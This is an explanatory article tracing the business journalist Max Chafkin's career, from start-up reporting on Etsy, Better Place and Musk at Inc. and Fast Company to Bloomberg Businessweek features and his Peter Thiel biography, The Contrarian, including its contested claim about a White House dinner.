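# Max Chafkin's career in business journalism, from Inc. and Fast Company to Bloomberg Businessweek

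## Start-up reporting at Inc. and Fast Company, 2005 to 2015

Max Chafkin is an American business journalist who writes mostly about technology companies and the people who own them. He is probably best known for *The Contrarian* (2021), his biography of the investor Peter Thiel, or for his work at Bloomberg Businessweek, which he joined in January 2016. Before that he spent about ten years writing about start-ups, first on the staff of Inc., a magazine for people who run small businesses, and later mainly for Fast Company, a business magazine that focuses on new companies and ideas.

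Early on, Chafkin met with Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, who both recur throughout his later work. Thiel co-founded the online payments company PayPal, made the first outside investment in Facebook and co-founded Palantir, which sells data-mining software to governments and companies. Musk ran a competing payments start-up, X.com, which merged with Thiel's company, and went on to lead the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Both belong to the "PayPal Mafia", the early PayPal founders and employees who later started and funded many other technology companies. The group also includes the founders of YouTube and Yelp.

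### Technology as a sideshow

Chafkin got his first job in journalism at Inc., around 2005. He described how this came about in a 2021 interview with the columnist Barry Ritholtz, Bloomberg's *Max Chafkin on the Social Good of Tech Companies (Podcast)*. His father had worked in business, he had read *Moneyball*, Michael Lewis's book about the business side of a winning baseball team, and he liked the idea that a business story could reveal something about the rest of the world.

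As a young reporter, Chafkin came to cover technology more or less by default. The dot-com crash was only a few years past, and senior writers at the magazine told him that internet companies were stupid and lost money. Because nobody there thought the subject mattered much, he could cover it as he liked. Chafkin recalled this some sixteen years later, when it was clear which companies had succeeded, so he may have remembered his colleagues as more dismissive than they were.

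The companies he covered were small. In March 2008 Inc. ran "Anything Could Happen", his article on Twitter and one of its founders, Evan Williams. MIT Technology Review's *What Is He Doing?* explains that Twitter asked its users what they were doing and published the answers, and that Williams also ran Obvious, a firm that developed web products. According to Longform's *Max Chafkin*, an annotated list of his articles, Twitter's main source of revenue at the time was subletting desks in an office it could not fill.

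Musk was only slightly better known. Inc. named him its Entrepreneur of the Year for 2007, and Chafkin wrote the profile. The Los Angeles Times' *Tastemakers* (2009) used the award to introduce Musk to its readers. (Chafkin recalls that a story on Musk first got him a short interview with Thiel.) Award profiles tend to flatter, but *Entrepreneur of the Year* describes Musk interviewing 20 candidates for chief executive of Tesla without finding one who suited him, while issuing orders about seat cushions and the shape of the headlights. He had even made a request about the trunk of a planned sedan, which Chafkin called odd because the engineers had not yet worked out how to power the car.

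Musk's most contentious order was to give Tesla's first car, the Roadster, a two-speed transmission so that it could go well over 100 miles an hour. Martin Eberhard, the co-founder and chief executive at the time, argued for a single-speed gearbox because it would be quicker and easier to build. Tesla enthusiasts discussing the profile in an online forum soon argued over the decision. One thought Musk had been right but conceded that the gearbox had caused Tesla a good deal of trouble.

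### Etsy's sellers and Argentina's founders

*Can Rob Kalin Scale Etsy?* (2011), Chafkin's feature on the online marketplace for handmade goods, opens at a party in Brooklyn, where two young designers are celebrating their new clothing store. They had made $1,000 to $2,000 a month in sales through Etsy, and its founder, Rob Kalin, had got them free workspace in New York. Kalin was telling the public that anyone could start a business from home by selling on Etsy.

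Chafkin calculated that Etsy's roughly 400,000 sellers had sold $314 million worth of goods in 2010, or about $785 each. He describes this as the figure after commissions, which appears to be a mistake, because dividing the total by 400,000 gives exactly $785 before any deductions. Sellers still had to pay Etsy's fees and buy their materials out of that amount. From the company's statistics, he estimated that fewer than 1,000 sellers made $30,000 a year or more, and he concluded that the only Etsy millionaires were its shareholders.

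He also telephoned sellers who were considered successes. Etsy had launched its blog series "Quit Your Day Job" by featuring Ryan McAbery, who made necklaces out of Scrabble tiles. She sold $96,000 of them in 2007, working 100 hours a week, and then sold the business for $7,000. When Chafkin reached her, she asked him to pass her name to anyone who needed a designer, because she wanted a paycheck. Another seller told him she cleared $11 on a crocheted doll that took two or three hours to make, or about $3.70 to $5.50 an hour.

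Low prices were one problem for full-time sellers, who had to compete with hobbyists who hardly counted their labor as a cost and with cheap copies from abroad. Another was Etsy's rule that sellers make their goods themselves, which meant that anyone successful enough to need a factory would have to leave. One of the designers from the Brooklyn party expected that to happen to him.

Chafkin still treated Kalin gently. He found him infuriating but "impossible to hate", and called the company "wonderfully new and idealistic". He was not the first to raise the doubt, since Fortune Small Business' *The Etsy Wars* (2009) had already reported that few of the artisans earned enough to give up their day jobs. Etsy partly answered his headline question in April 2015, when it went public as a $1.78 billion company. Lashinsky's *Etsy* (2015), in Fortune, records that Chad Dickerson had by then taken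 over as chief executive. The listing showed that the company could scale, but not whether its sellers could make a living.

A month after the Etsy article, Inc. published Chafkin's *A Constant Feeling of Crisis* (2011), for which he had traveled to Argentina. The United States was recovering from the 2008 financial crisis, and he wanted to know what Americans could learn from entrepreneurs who routinely lived with crises. The article opens with Santiago Bilinkis, co-founder of Officenet, at home with his wife and infant son on December 20, 2001, watching riots on television. Three weeks earlier, the government had frozen every bank account in the country. It later defaulted on $155 billion of debt, and unemployment reached 25 percent.

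Bilinkis was not surprised, because the rule of thumb in Argentina was one financial crisis every ten years, and it had been eleven since the last. His co-founder, Andy Freire, told Chafkin that he tried not to laugh when American friends complained about a 5 percent fall in retail sales, because Officenet's sales had once dropped 65 percent in a month. Chafkin criticizes the Argentine state, which had spent more than it collected for decades and printed money to cover the gap, and presents the founders as the people to learn from. That angle suited a magazine whose readers ran businesses, and it is much kinder to entrepreneurs than what he wrote three years later.

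### Leaving the staff

Chafkin rose to senior writer at Inc. He credits Jane Berentson, the magazine's editor, who had come from The Wall Street Journal, as his mentor. When he asked her permission to take on a freelance project, she said he would have to leave the staff to do it. But she also told him that he ought to leave, and arranged things to make it easy for him. He told Bloomberg in 2021 that keeping him would probably have suited her better, and that a mentor's job includes letting people leave.

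From 2012 he was a contributing writer at Fast Company, and he also wrote regularly for Vanity Fair. These dates come from a staff memo by Ellen Pollock, then editor of Bloomberg Businessweek, reprinted in *Bloomberg Businessweek hires Markets & Finance editor, names Etc. editor* (Roush, 2016). He covered the fight over the video game series Call of Duty for Vanity Fair in June 2013. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Contrarian* (2021) also credits him with an earlier book, *Design Crazy*.

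### Better Place

*A Broken Place* (2014), Chafkin's Fast Company article on the electric-car company Better Place, best shows how he works. Better Place's founder, Shai Agassi, was an Israeli software executive who had sold a company to the German firm SAP for $400 million and then risen quickly there. In 2005 he asked himself how to run a whole country without oil.

His answer was to separate the car from its battery. A full battery lasted only about 80 miles, so robots at roadside stations would reach under the car and replace the empty battery with a charged one in about five minutes. As with a mobile phone, customers would buy the hardware cheaply and then pay for a subscription to the network. Renault agreed to build the car, and investors put in roughly $900 million, much of it venture capital.

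Chafkin goes through Agassi's public promises and the company's planning figures and compares them with what happened.

| | Promise or plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the car | About half that of a gasoline car; $20,000 in Denmark | About $35,000 in Israel, plus $12,000 for four years' use of the network; $37,000 in Denmark without the battery |
| Range | At least 100 miles | Close to 80 miles |
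| Cost of a swap station | About $500,000 | At least $2 million |
| Number of cars | 100,000 ordered for 2011 to 2016 | About 1,400 on the road when liquidation began in 2013 |

Better Place's contract with Renault required it to pay close to $32,000 for each car and battery, so it would have lost money on every car it sold for $20,000. When Chafkin asked former executives whether Agassi had lost touch with reality about the price, they said no. Agassi admitted in private that the deal was bad, but he expected to sign a second carmaker and then force Renault to renegotiate.

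Agassi never got a second carmaker. General Motors offered to have Better Place run charging points for its forthcoming Chevrolet Volt. The work would probably have made no profit, but it might have started a relationship. Agassi told the GM executives that the Volt was a stupid car and that he would be giving his own away. One of his investors, who had arranged the meeting and attended it, called this "a complete absurdity".

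The stations made things worse because forty of them in Israel, which were supposed to cost $20 million, would actually have cost at least $80 million. Better Place needed more drivers to cover the higher cost. It would have had to sell as many as 30,000 cars in Israel to break even, and by November 2012 it had sold 500.

Better Place spent freely. It put at least $5 million into a visitor center inside a converted oil tank, with a life-size hologram of Agassi. It spent $60 million on a navigation system that a former board member compared to a $29.95 TomTom. A vice president had to follow electric-vehicle policy in Poland, where the company did no business. Few managers knew anything about cars, and Agassi's younger brother, a former SAP account manager, was in charge of building the swap stations. By the time the car went on sale in January 2012, the company was losing more than $500,000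 a day. It had raised about $650,000 for every car it put on the road when it declared bankruptcy in May 2013.

To report the story, Chafkin went to Israel, where he drove the car through Tel Aviv with a former employee and saw the visitor center while workers were taking it apart. A Better Place driver who blogged as Brian of London guided him, according to Green Car Reports. Chafkin interviewed former employees, investors and board members, many of whom would not let him use their names. He also pursued Agassi for most of a year by Facebook, email and telephone, and once in person at a seaside café, but Agassi never agreed to speak on the record.

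Other accounts largely support Chafkin's central claims. InsideEVs' *New Better Place Post-Mortem Pins All Blame on Agassi's Megalomania* had independently put the cost of a station above $2 million, using the public filings of Better Place's largest shareholder. A former technology chief of the Australian branch, writing in Cosmos, also blamed internal causes for the failure. A customer took a milder view in The Forward's *What Killed One of Israel's Highest Flying Hi-Tech Start-Ups?*, blaming a "perfect storm" of unexpected changes and bad luck, along with an unbending commitment to battery swapping. Chafkin mentions bad luck too, and a weak board, but he blames Agassi much more.

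His weakest evidence is about Agassi's state of mind. Much of it comes from unnamed former colleagues with grievances, one of whom had searched a psychiatric manual for a diagnosis. His argument does not depend much on this evidence, because with those station costs and that contract, Better Place would probably have failed even under a humbler founder.

Agassi had presented his plan at the TED conference in February 2009 and received a lengthy standing ovation. In 2021 Chafkin told the Longform podcast that a good way to find stories is to look up people who have given TED Talks and "figure out what they're lying about". He complained that the press inflates start-ups because of such talks, so that a company like Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing start-up, can do real harm while more worthwhile efforts go without the attention they deserve. Better Place closely fits this pattern. Wired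 had put Agassi on its cover, and Fast Company itself had listed him among the most creative people in business, as Chafkin acknowledges in his article. Tesla, whose strategy Agassi had dismissed as too cautious, delivered its 25,000th car while Better Place was being sold for scrap.

"Lying" is a stronger word than the article supports, though. Agassi knew that his price was wrong, but he seems to have believed much of the rest. The method works either way, since a reporter can compare a promise with a contract without knowing what the speaker believed.

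Chafkin had already used much the same method on Etsy's marketing in 2011. That was arguably harder, because Etsy's sales were growing by 74 percent a year and people expected it to go public, whereas Better Place had already failed when he wrote about it. His treatment of the founder changed more. He had warmed to Etsy's founder, Kalin, despite the numbers, but the last section of the Better Place article is headed "Show no remorse". Some of that difference must reflect the companies themselves, since Etsy succeeded and Better Place lost its investors' money.

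Chafkin was also writing about bigger subjects. In October 2015 Fast Company ran his cover story on the ride-hailing company Uber, and Vanity Fair ran another on Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Pollock singled out both three months later, when she announced that Businessweek had hired him to cover the technology industry.

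## Writer, editor and columnist at Bloomberg Businessweek

Chafkin started at Businessweek on January 19, 2016. He spent about two and a half years there as a technology writer and four as an editor, then went back to writing in June 2022. The magazine dates from 1929, and the financial news company Bloomberg bought it in 2009. Bloomberg Media's *Brad Stone Named Editor of Bloomberg Businessweek* (2024) lists 2,700 reporters and analysts in the newsroom that supports the magazine. Chafkin shared the byline with colleagues on two of his larger early features.

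### Inside Intel and ESPN

The first, with Ian King in June 2016, explained how Intel makes the processors that run data centers. Intel rarely talks about how it makes them, but it let Businessweek into its factory in Hillsboro, Oregon, that May for the fullest tour it had given since President Obama came in 2011, according to OPEX Society's *How Intel Makes a Chip*.

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a polished disk of silicon 12 inches across. Machines print tiny patterns on the wafer with light, a process called photolithography, add very thin films of other materials, and etch material away. TelecomTV's *The making of a data center chip* quotes the article's count of more than 2,000 such steps over three months. The factory then cuts each wafer into a hundred or so thumbnail-sized pieces and seals each one in a ceramic package.

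No one touches the wafers along the way. Hundreds of robots on overhead tracks carry them from tool to tool in sealed pods about the size of a microwave oven, according to Benzinga's *Have You Ever Wondered How Intel Chips Are Made?* Longform describes the environment as 1,000 times more sterile than a hospital.

Chafkin and King compared the three months with the one month that Boeing needs to build a Dreamliner. The line is good, but the comparison is slightly odd because a wafer yields about a hundred chips, while an assembly line yields one airplane at a time. The length of the process matters mainly because a mistake in an early step can waste all the work that follows, which helps explain why making chips is so risky and expensive.

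Intel chose what the reporters saw, whereas Chafkin had reported on Better Place without its founder's help. Intel's control is less of a drawback here than it would be in a story about the company's finances, since Intel had little reason to mislead anyone about photolithography.

In March 2017 Chafkin and Ira Boudway wrote about how the sports network ESPN was being hurt by cord-cutting, in which people cancel cable television and watch online instead. Slashdot's *ESPN Has Seen the Future of TV* reproduces their main figures, which came from the ratings company Nielsen. ESPN had lost more than 12 million subscribers since 2011, including 621,000 in one month in the fall of 2016, its worst month ever.

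These losses were expensive because cable companies pay ESPN a monthly fee for every household that receives the channel, including those where nobody watches sports. Sports Business Daily (2017) reported three months later that the fee was $8. At that price, the households lost in that one month had been worth about $60 million a year, and all 12 million had been worth roughly $1.15 billion a year.

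ESPN was also paying heavily for the right to show games. Many of the employees it laid off blamed the size of its contract with the National Basketball Association, though its executives vehemently denied this. But the company was far from failing. Sports Business Daily still ranked it as by far the biggest and most profitable business in pay television, with enough cash to buy the rights it wanted.

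The obvious answer was to sell sports directly to people online, and in February 2018 Bob Iger, the chief executive of ESPN's parent company Disney, said ESPN would launch a streaming service for $5 a month. Techdirt's *ESPN Still Isn't Quite Getting The Message Cord Cutters Are Sending* (2018) harshly criticized how long this had taken. The price may explain the delay, since ESPN would need eight streaming customers to replace the fees from five cable households, before paying for the service.

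The headline of Chafkin and Boudway's article, "ESPN Has Seen the Future of TV and They're Not Really Into It", still fit seven years later. MIT Sloan's *ESPN Navigates a New World Order* (2024) described ESPN and its competitors as still trying to get as much as they could out of cable while preparing for streaming. Warner Bros. Discovery, for instance, had begun showing the same basketball games on its cable channel and its streaming service.

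### The Instagram account and the hole in the parking lot

Chafkin himself appeared in some of his other stories. In November 2016 he tried to become a professional influencer, someone businesses pay to post advertisements on Instagram. He had a couple of hundred followers at the time and occasionally posted a picture of a cat. getAbstract's *Confessions of an Instagram Influencer* names L'Oréal and Condé Nast among the companies that signed deals with influencers.

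He explained the method in a public radio interview in December, WFAE's *'Bloomberg' Reporter Enlists Experts To Become An Instagram Influencer* (2016). He had an agent, a fashion photographer and someone to help with his clothes. They shot all the portraits in one day, which he said was common in the trade. He spent about 12 hours changing outfits and finding walls to lean against. The first picture, dated November 5, shows him in a bomber jacket against a lamppost, looking off to the side.

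Chafkin found that pictures of oneself do best on Instagram, but that followers get bored without some variety. He tried photographing his own breakfasts, but they were not good enough. So he bought pictures of lattes from a professional for $20 each, and these did much better than his own avocado toast.

When he compared the new pictures with his old ones, those that looked most like him had done worst. He concluded that the platform's design encourages people to show an airbrushed version of their lives, which suits advertisers. He may well be right, but his experiment is poor evidence. He had changed the photographer, the clothes and the character at once, so the old pictures may have done badly because they were amateur snapshots. Any followers he gained that month would also have given the later pictures an advantage.

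Chafkin came to his other, more interesting finding by accident. He had not told his friends or his mother about the project, and many of them assumed he was having a midlife crisis and said nothing to him. He found the month stressful and concluded that these platforms had become a large part of people's identities, "even as ridiculous as they are". A reporter who only interviewed influencers could easily have missed this.

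By February 2017, Chafkin was writing about Elon Musk again, nearly ten years after profiling him for Inc. Musk had complained about Los Angeles traffic the previous December and announced on Twitter that he would drill tunnels to get around it. According to *Elon Musk Has Already Started Boring That Tunnel He's Been Talking About* (Morris, 2017), he was still promoting the idea on February 3, the day he met President Trump. Chafkin's cover story established that Musk was digging, though many people might reasonably have taken the tweets for a joke.

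The hole, in the SpaceX parking lot, was a little over 15 feet deep. Musk argued that flying cars would be noisy and might drop debris on people, whereas tunnels could form a three-dimensional network out of everybody's way. *We read that Elon Musk tunnel-boring story so you don’t have to* (2017), a post on a blog about flying cars, summarized the article and complained that its details were shallow.

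That complaint is fair about the project but less fair about Chafkin. With Better Place, he could compare the founder's promises with a signed contract and several years of spending. Musk's project was still a trench in a parking lot, so Chafkin could confirm that work had begun and explain what Musk wanted, but he had few results to test the plan against.

### Features editor, 2018 to 2022

On June 4, 2018, Businessweek made Chafkin a features editor under Jim Aley. *Chafkin tapped as Bloomberg Businessweek features editor* (Roush, 2018) reprints the memo announcing the appointment, by Joel Weber, the magazine's editor, and Brad Stone, who ran Bloomberg's technology team. They praised Chafkin for collaborating on tight deadlines, and mentioned the Instagram experiment and his time in "subterranean muck with Elon Musk".

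Weber and Stone made Chafkin responsible for "conceiving, assigning, shepherding, and editing" features, which are long articles built on original reporting. A features editor also considers writers' proposals and works with writers during the reporting as well as on the drafts. The job gave Chafkin some say over what the magazine investigated and how the articles read. Some of the features would come from the technology team he had been working with.

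Weber and Stone also expected him to keep reporting and writing, and he did. Lindsay and Catucci introduced him as "a reporter and editor" when they interviewed him about *The Contrarian* in *My Internet*. His own articles from these years show only part of his work, because the byline goes to the writer even when an editor supplies the idea for a feature and rewrites half of it.

Two of the announcements about Chafkin's career contain wrong dates. Weber and Stone wrote that he had joined Bloomberg in 2015, and Roush (2022), in *Chafkin returning to writing for Bloomberg Businessweek*, wrote that he had been features editor since January 2016. Memos from the time of each appointment give the correct dates. Ellen Pollock announced on January 4, 2016 that he would start as a writer on January 19, and Adweek's *Businessweek Adds 3* reported the same position. The 2018 memo announced that he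 would become an editor "beginning today". The 2022 notice probably gives the month he arrived as the month he was promoted.

### A column, and a bet against self-driving cars

Roush reported on June 8, 2022, that Chafkin would write a column, a newsletter and features. He would no longer be responsible for other people's articles. The column also gave him a regular place to argue a position under his own name, which an editor seldom has.

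In a feature that October, he argued that self-driving cars were going nowhere. Jalopnik's *$100 Billion And 10 Years Of Development Later* quotes it at length. Very few self-driving cars were on the road almost 20 years after the first demonstrations and six years after companies had started offering rides. Most were in the warm, southern Sun Belt because they could not cope with bad weather. They also struggled with construction, animals, traffic cones and crossing guards.

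Chafkin had the most fun with the industry term "unprotected left turns", meaning turns across oncoming traffic, which he pointed out most people just call left turns. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, had recalled all its cars after one failed to handle such a turn and contributed to a crash that injured two people. Cruise's spokesman said that the company had "moved the timeline to the left" and was expanding to Austin and Phoenix, and that the recall did not affect its current operations.

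Chafkin also collected failures from social media. A Waymo car that had failed to handle a traffic cone drove away from the technician sent to rescue it. A group of modified Chevrolet Bolts stopped and blocked an intersection, and a Tesla drove very slowly into the tail of a private jet. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that investors had by then put about $100 billion into the field. Chafkin described an emerging consensus that robotaxis might be decades away or might never arrive.

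His most quotable source was Anthony Levandowski, a pioneer of self-driving technology who had become one of its critics. Levandowski guessed that the combined revenue of all robotaxi and robot-truck companies was perhaps a million dollars, and more likely close to zero. He and Chafkin appeared on the Bloomberg podcast episode *Will Self-Driving Cars Be ‘Just Five Years Away’... Forever?* to explain why self-driving was so hard.

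This was a mostly fair description of 2022, but the forecast was wrong. By early 2026 Waymo was selling hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week in cities including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Even 200,000 rides at $10 each would bring in $2 million a week, twice Levandowski's higher guess for the whole industry. Chafkin did better on Cruise, whose robotaxis General Motors stopped funding in December 2024. His point about the weather also lasted longer, because Waymo expanded mainly in places with mild winters.

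Chafkin compared the promises with the results, much as he had in his Better Place article. The approach worked better there because Better Place's problem was arithmetic, and no demonstration could have fixed its contract with Renault. A car that cannot turn left may only need better software, and one would expect to see $100 billion without revenue shortly before either success or failure. The videos also cannot show how often cars fail, because people share the trips that go wrong.

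### Excel and the AI start-ups

Stone became Businessweek's editor in January 2024, and the magazine moved from a weekly print edition to a monthly one that year, with more emphasis on long articles, audio and video. By May 2025 Chafkin's title was senior reporter, according to iHeartMedia's (2025) announcement of a podcast he co-hosts. Podcasts had become a normal part of a writer's job at the magazine. When it hired Chris Beam as a senior writer in 2026, Stone listed them alongside features, essays and newsletters in a memo published in *Bloomberg Businessweek hires Beam as senior writer* (Roush, 2026).

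In December 2025, Chafkin and his colleague Dina Bass discussed Microsoft Excel, which had just turned 40, and the effect of AI on its business in Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Excel Conquered Corporate America* (2025). A Bloomberg feature that month covered the same story and the question of why neither free competitors nor AI had displaced Excel.

According to the feature, as summarized in Slashdot's *Microsoft Excel Turns 40, Remains Stubbornly Unkillable* (2025), Microsoft's engineers set out in 1983 to copy Lotus 1-2-3, which had itself copied VisiCalc, a spreadsheet for the Apple II. VisiCalc's creator, Dan Bricklin, never patented it. He told Bloomberg that with a patent there would be "a Bricklin Building at MIT, instead of a Gates Building". One Slashdot reader doubted this because LANPAR, an electronic spreadsheet from 1969, might have undermined any patent.

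Microsoft sold Excel together with its other office programs, and companies came to organize their work around it. Google has offered a free alternative since 2006, but people mostly use it for casual jobs such as potluck sign-up sheets. Excel has an estimated 500 million paying users.

The feature's best evidence about AI came from venture capitalists, who said that nearly every AI spreadsheet start-up they met was building on top of Excel rather than trying to replace it. Semafor's *Why Excel is AI-proof* (2025) gave another reason to think Excel was safe from AI, which was that chatbots struggled with calculations. That reason no longer holds, because AI models have since become very good at them. The start-ups' choice is harder to dismiss because it depends on where businesses already keep their work.

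Microsoft's revenue is weaker evidence. Commercial sales of Microsoft 365, the bundle that includes Excel, had grown 17 percent in a year, but customers were also paying for Word and PowerPoint, and sales can rise with prices as well as with use. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was putting AI models into Excel so that software agents could work in it. If that succeeds, Microsoft could keep collecting subscription fees even as people open fewer spreadsheets themselves.

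## How his reporting came to center on Peter Thiel

Chafkin briefly interviewed Thiel about Musk in 2007 or 2008. He told Barry Ritholtz in a 2021 Bloomberg Radio interview that he had met Thiel only a handful of times over the following years.

Chafkin compared the start-up world between about 2005 and 2016 to the game Six Degrees of Kevin Bacon, because nearly every company led back to Thiel within a few steps, often through someone in the PayPal Mafia. Yet most Americans had never heard of Thiel. He had run PayPal for only a couple of years, left as soon as eBay took it over, and since then had worked mainly behind the scenes as an investor, so a reporter could write about his companies for years without having to write about him.

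In 2016, a jury awarded the wrestler Hulk Hogan $140 million in a lawsuit against the gossip publisher Gawker, which had posted a sex tape of him. It then emerged that Thiel, whom Gawker had outed as gay in 2007, had secretly paid for the lawsuit. In July, Thiel spoke for Donald Trump at the Republican National Convention. In October, he donated $1.25 million to support Trump's campaign, days after the release of a tape on which Trump seemed to endorse sexual assault. In December, he brought the heads of the largest technology companies to Trump Tower.

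In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *How Peter Thiel’s Contrarianism Shaped Silicon Valley — and America* (2021), Chafkin said people asked why Thiel, "a futurist who happens to be gay, who happens to be an immigrant", would support Donald Trump. In WhoWhatWhy's *Peter Thiel Is the New Koch*, he answered that Thiel had railed against political correctness since his student days and liked a politician who would say the unsayable. David Runciman, reviewing Chafkin's book in the London Review of Books, stressed a more calculating motive. If Trump lost, Thiel would only look as provocative as usual, and if Trump won, Thiel would have access that the rest of Silicon Valley lacked.

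Penguin Press published *The Contrarian* on September 21, 2021. Businessweek ran an excerpt, *We Wanted Flying Cars. Instead We Got Targeted Ads* (Chafkin, 2021), in its September 20 issue. It opens with the Trump Tower meeting. Bloomberg published the online version as *Peter Thiel Gamed Silicon Valley, Donald Trump, and Democracy to Make Billions*, promising to reveal Thiel as "just another rich guy desperate to keep his fortune from the IRS".

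The tax story concerned Thiel's Roth IRA, a type of retirement account that Congress designed for middle-class savers. They pay tax on the money they put in, then capped at $2,000 a year, but not on what it earns. Thiel used his account to buy PayPal shares for fractions of a penny each, and later put some of the gains into early shares of Palantir and Facebook. Chafkin estimated that the account held about $6 billion by the end of 2019. Savers may not use these accounts to buy shares in companies they control, but Thiel influenced his companies without legally controlling them. The investigative newsroom ProPublica broke the story when Chafkin's book was already in galleys, which he called "kind of heartbreaking".

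### Reporting on someone who would not cooperate

Thiel was sometimes a little unhelpful, but he did not try to stop the book. Chafkin approached him early on, met several times with his press staff, and finally met him in Los Angeles. Chafkin found him very guarded, even though the meeting was off the record. Chafkin also sent Thiel's team items to check, according to Vator. The book includes some of their replies. For example, when classmates recalled Thiel saying that people worried too much about apartheid, his spokesperson answered that he had never supported it, according to The New Republic's review.

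Accounts of Chafkin's access to Thiel differ. Kirkus Reviews (2021) credits him with interviews with Thiel, and a reviewer excerpted by Book Marks counted two, both off the record and a decade apart. Alta Journal, which hosted an event with Chafkin, reports that Thiel did not sit for an interview. These sources may only disagree about whether an off-the-record meeting counts as an interview. Either way, Thiel never gave answers that Chafkin could quote.

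Chafkin interviewed more than 150 people about Thiel, including former employees, colleagues, friends and classmates, and consulted a long paper trail. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, talked to Chafkin about Thiel's suggestions for government jobs, which were too extreme even for Trump's White House. Many others insisted on anonymity because they feared retribution.

Part of their fear was financial. A start-up raising money wants several investors to compete for its shares, which pushes up the price, so even a founder who would never take Thiel's money wants him as a possible bidder. Chafkin found that people who hated Thiel would not talk because they might need him later.

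But Chafkin also found sources in that network. Thiel had invested in dozens or perhaps hundreds of companies, and many of their employees knew a lot without being close to him. They had less to lose, so Chafkin started with them and moved on to people closer to Thiel.

The lawsuit that Thiel secretly funded against Gawker gave sources another reason to keep quiet. Chafkin said he was scared of Thiel but would be just as worried writing about Pierre Omidyar or Reid Hoffman, two liberal billionaires, because any of them could now secretly pay for a lawsuit.

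This way of reporting is better at showing what Thiel did than what he is like. Ball, reviewing the book for The Spectator, thought it more successful as a revisionist history of Silicon Valley than as a biography. He complained that readers learn Thiel has been with his husband for decades but learn nothing about the relationship. The New Republic's reviewer called the lack of access "a curious strength", because it kept attention on the people Thiel connects. That is true, but it is a weaker defense because Chafkin also set out to discover what Thiel believes.

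### An ideology and its political uses

Chafkin argues that Thiel created the ideology that defines Silicon Valley, in which companies pursue technological progress relentlessly and worry little about the costs to society. The ideology starts with contrarianism, since Thiel thinks the majority is often wrong because people agree with one another to please their friends and colleagues. This belief is useful to a venture capitalist, who has little to gain from an investment everyone already likes, but Thiel made it a philosophy of life. As Chafkin describes him, Thiel thinks breaking rules is how progress happens and therefore a social good, whereas most people would accept only that a start-up may sometimes get away with it.

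Thiel also believes that a company should grow as big as it can, as fast as it can, until it has no real competitors. He often says that "competition is for losers." His venture capital firm, Founders Fund, promised never to fire a founder, though Thiel himself had organized the coup that removed Elon Musk as PayPal's chief executive while Musk was on his honeymoon. Thiel also helped arrange Facebook's ownership so that Mark Zuckerberg controls the company with less than half of the shares. Chafkin accepts that a small company may need this attitude, but he objects that Facebook kept it after reaching about three billion users, when nobody could remove Zuckerberg without his consent.

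It is less clear how much of this Thiel caused. His influence at Facebook is easy to trace because he advised Zuckerberg and sat on the board. Elsewhere Chafkin often has to infer it from a resemblance. Jacobin's *Peter Thiel Embodies Silicon Valley’s Conservative Past and Dystopian Future* (2021) takes the book to show that Thiel is typical of the industry despite appearing to be an exception. If so, many founders might have behaved the same way without him. A reviewer on Book Marks thought Chafkin was groping toward this more interesting idea, a "hidden affinity" between Thiel and the industry, but kept returning to Thiel's personal power.

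The political half of the argument depends heavily on Palantir. Chafkin compares Thiel to the Koch brothers, the industrialists who financed conservative causes for decades, because he thinks both treated business and politics as one project. Palantir was tiny compared with the other companies at the Trump Tower meeting, but its chief executive, Alex Karp, was included. Over the next few years Palantir won more than $1 billion in government contracts, including one from the Army worth as much as $800 million.

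Chafkin told WhoWhatWhy that "you can't draw a straight line" from the meeting to the contracts, but he told Ritholtz that Thiel's early support for Trump was a huge reason for Palantir's success. The first claim is safer, because Palantir had sued the Army in 2016 under a law that requires it to consider cheaper commercial products, and a judge ruled in Palantir's favor about a week before the election. The ruling forced the Army to reconsider how it bought such software, and Palantir later won the big contract in a test in front of soldiers. Access to Trump may well have helped, but Palantir would have had a decent chance at that contract under Hillary Clinton too.

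Chafkin is more convincing when he questions Thiel's skill as an investor. He shows that Thiel urged Zuckerberg in 2006 to sell Facebook to Yahoo for $1 billion, and that Thiel sold much of his own stock at $20 a share after the company went public in 2012. By March 2021 a share cost about $300. Thiel foresaw the 2008 crash, but his hedge fund mistimed its bets and ended the year down. Runciman concluded that Thiel was a nervous investor like almost everybody else, not a genius.

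### The White House dinner

Chafkin's most contested claim concerns a White House dinner on October 22, 2019. NBC News revealed the dinner a month later and Facebook confirmed it, according to Euronews (2019). Ben Smith's 2020 New York Times column, *What's Facebook's Deal With Donald Trump?* (WRAL), reported that Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and adviser, had arranged the dinner on short notice because Mark Zuckerberg was in Washington for a hearing on cryptocurrency. Trump and Thiel both attended.

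Chafkin reported that Thiel later told a confidant that Zuckerberg and Kushner had reached an understanding during the meal. Facebook would continue to avoid fact-checking political speech, and as long as it did, the administration would refrain from heavy-handed regulation. Truth or Fiction's *New Book Claims Zuckerberg Let Trump Lie to Avoid Federal Oversight* reproduces the passage from an excerpt in New York magazine. The confidant described what Facebook would promote as "state-sanctioned conservatism".

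The claim is second-hand at best. Thiel was at the dinner, but Chafkin apparently learned what Thiel said about it from the unnamed confidant. Thiel also had an obvious interest in appearing to have brought the two sides together. People usually describe the understanding as one with Trump, but in the passage, Zuckerberg reaches it with Kushner.

Zuckerberg had already said in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2020), more than a year before the book came out, that there was "no deal of any kind." He pointed to the $5 billion in fines, the antitrust investigations and the executive order that Facebook had faced under Trump. When the excerpt appeared, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company had announced its policy before the dinner, TheWrap reported.

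Stone was right about the dates, so the dinner cannot have produced the policy. In *Facebook, Elections and Political Speech*, Facebook's head of global affairs, Clegg (2019), explained the policy four weeks before the dinner and said it was already more than a year old. Zuckerberg also defended it in a speech at Georgetown University on October 17.

This does not fully refute the claim, because Chafkin wrote that Facebook would "continue" the policy. A promise to keep it would still have mattered, since Facebook was under pressure to drop it. Senator Elizabeth Warren was attacking the company over the policy, Facebook had refused a request from Joe Biden's campaign to remove a false advertisement, and more than 250 employees had signed a letter of protest.

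It is harder to see what Facebook got in return, even if Kushner did promise to hold regulators off. One person briefed on the Justice Department's antitrust inquiry into Facebook told Smith that it was "not real at all", while those into Google and Amazon were mature. But in May 2020 Trump signed the executive order that Zuckerberg complained about, which targeted the legal protection of social media companies. That December, with Trump still in office, the Federal Trade Commission sued to break Facebook up.

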